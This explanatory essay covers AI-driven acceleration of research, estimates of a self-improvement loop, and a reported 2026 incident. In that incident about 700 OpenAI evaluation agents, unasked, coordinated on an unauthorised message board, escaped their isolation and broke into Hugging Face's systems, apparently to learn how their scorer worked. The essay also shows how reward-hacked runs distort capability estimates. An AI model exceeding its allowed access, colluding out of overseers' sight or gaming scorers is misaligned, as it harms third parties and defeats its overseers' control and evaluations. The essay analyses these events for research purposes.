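As an invented example, suppose a developer's models used to gain 15 index points a year and then gained 30 in one year. The pace may have doubled on the first day and stayed there, or it may have started at 15 points a year and grown exponentially, reaching about 53 points a year by the end.

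| | Pace doubles once | Pace keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| Gain after 6 months | 15 | 10 |
| Gain after 12 months | 30 | 30 |
| Gain in the second year | 30 | 105 |

Halfway through the year, the two paths differ by about 5 points. That gap could be hard to see when each new model provides only one noisy measurement, but in the second year it is unmistakable.

Rodriguez describes Anthropic's scores as a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025, which seems to fit the first column better. But METR also believes that other factors played a larger part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. If the new line is straight, gains from other sources must have shrunk as AI's contribution grew.

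Answers from Anthropic's staff suggest a much steeper increase. Their fourfold estimate came from a poll of 130 research employees in March 2026. By October, users of the best internal model were reporting about a twelvefold increase in informal polls. METR considers the October answers very weak evidence, partly because people put little effort into answering and partly because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

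Amdahl's law puts a number on the second point. If AI makes a share f of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest alone, the overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − f + f/12).

This equals 2 when f is about 0.55, so a twelvefold gain on a little over half the work is enough to explain a doubled pace. Doing that share of the work instantly would raise the total only to 2.2. For a much larger gain, AI would have to speed up some of the remaining work, such as choosing experiments or waiting for their results. Anthropic reports that code review is already a limit, because its engineers struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it.

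Before METR published its findings, the writer Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If that strength works like Burtsev's reproduction number, its present value is between 0.1 and 0.2, and a lead of 10 units would shrink to 1 or 2 after one development cycle. The rough figures of Cunningham and colleagues put the loop at about 0.6 of the required strength, which is three to six times Naam's estimate. Both estimates are based on incomplete data.

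AI can double the pace of research in a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself, so METR's result doesn't refute Naam. But if METR is right about the cause, the result makes a very weak loop less plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation leaves less than a year until fully recursive self-improvement. Cotra gives a similarly short timeline for superintelligence, but only if the acceleration compounds. METR saw no bottleneck likely to prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident.

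### The Hugging Face incident

Anthropic's figures concern agents that did what people asked. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems when they broke, unasked, into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible.

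METR investigated and published its results on 26 August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive seemed to be finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers. METR was independent but, as with its work at Anthropic, had some connection to the company. Its *Featured Research* page lists OpenAI among the companies that have given it access and tokens.

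When OpenAI discovered on 20 July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that runs the sealed environments used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while other research continued.

A separate restriction shows how pausing work on one model can move it to others and leave a developer's overall loop running at almost full size. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its model Astra to more secure environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall.

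### Reward hacking or instrumental convergence?

If the agents wanted the scoring rules so that they could satisfy the scorer without doing the task, this was attempted reward hacking, and unusually broad because it involved another company's computers. But knowing the rules could also have helped them do the task properly. Calling the incident reward hacking without qualification would require evidence that the agents used what they learned, or meant to use it, to get credit they hadn't earned.

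Instrumental convergence is the thesis that very different final goals lead agents to the same means. This incident can't show that, because the agents were all taking part in the same evaluation, but it could still be one case of what the thesis predicts. Knowledge of the scorer is valuable only to an agent that cares about its score, whereas access to more computers and a way of coordinating with hundreds of other agents would be useful for almost any purpose. That is why Omohundro and Bostrom expected capable agents to seek such things.

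A more mundane explanation is also possible. The evaluation called for breaking into systems, and an agent that has practised this may carry on past the boundary it was given without having worked out that access to Hugging Face would help. The same doubt arose about Yudelson and Ivanov's model, because its training had rewarded cheating on other tasks.

Varying how useful the break-in is would help to separate these explanations. Researchers could repeat the evaluation in a closed simulation and tell half of the agents exactly how the scorer works. Those agents should then stop targeting outside systems if they were after that information, and continue if they were acting out of habit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied usefulness in the same way in *Instrumental Choices*. Repeating the evaluation with a task unrelated to hacking, such as translation, would test whether the behaviour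 depends on being assigned to hack.

The share of agents that took part in the incident, 700 of 1,200 (58%), is a poor estimate of the chance that an agent in this position would attack someone. The agents were in contact, so one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. Statistically, the incident is closer to a single observation than to 700. We also can't take the 500 that stayed out as evidence of restraint, because some may have had nothing left to do.

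This incident shows that a leading developer's isolation measures could fail, that agents could coordinate on a large scale without authorisation, and that the harm could reach another company before the developer knew its agents were involved. A single incident can't show how often this happens. One escape in 100 evaluations would call for a very different response from one in 100,000, and the public record doesn't include the number of evaluations run. The Indian Express mentions several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026, so this was not an isolated case, but the incidents that become public are not a random sample.

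### When cheating counts as success

Reward hacking also makes it harder to tell how capable an agent is. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at anywhere from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how one counts the runs in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

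An invented example shows how the same runs can give such different answers. A model attempts ten tasks at each of three lengths:

| Length of task | Solved honestly | Cheated | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 64 hours | 1 | 5 | 4 |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rates are 70%, 40% and 10%. A line through these rates on a logarithmic scale of task length crosses 50% at about 10 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rates are 80%, 70% and 60%, and the line crosses 50% at about 256 hours, four times the length of the longest task in the test. Leaving out the runs with cheating puts the crossing at about 21 hours.

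None of these estimates is definitively correct. Counting every cheat as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the cheat hadn't been available, while counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. The range between the two is wide because cheating becomes more common as tasks get longer. The largest estimates also rest on extrapolation. METR had already described Mythos Preview's estimate of 16 hours or more as near the upper end of what its tasks could measure.

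Depending on how cheating is counted, estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon range from 11.3 to 270 hours, a factor of about 24, or 4.6 doublings. Anthropic says that time horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, so the difference equals about 18 months of progress at that rate. The counting method also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol improves on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released earlier in 2026 and which managed tasks of about 12 hours. The lowest estimate is slightly below that, and the highest is more than 20 times as long.

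A self-improvement loop that selects by score would make this worse if it also selected for cheating. Each new version would show a longer horizon under one rule and a flat or falling one under the other. The same problem could affect the index behind METR's estimate for Anthropic, because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check. METR warns that the index may exaggerate the real improvement. If newer models cheated more often on those tasks and nobody corrected for it, the index would rise faster even if the models' honest work improved no faster than before.
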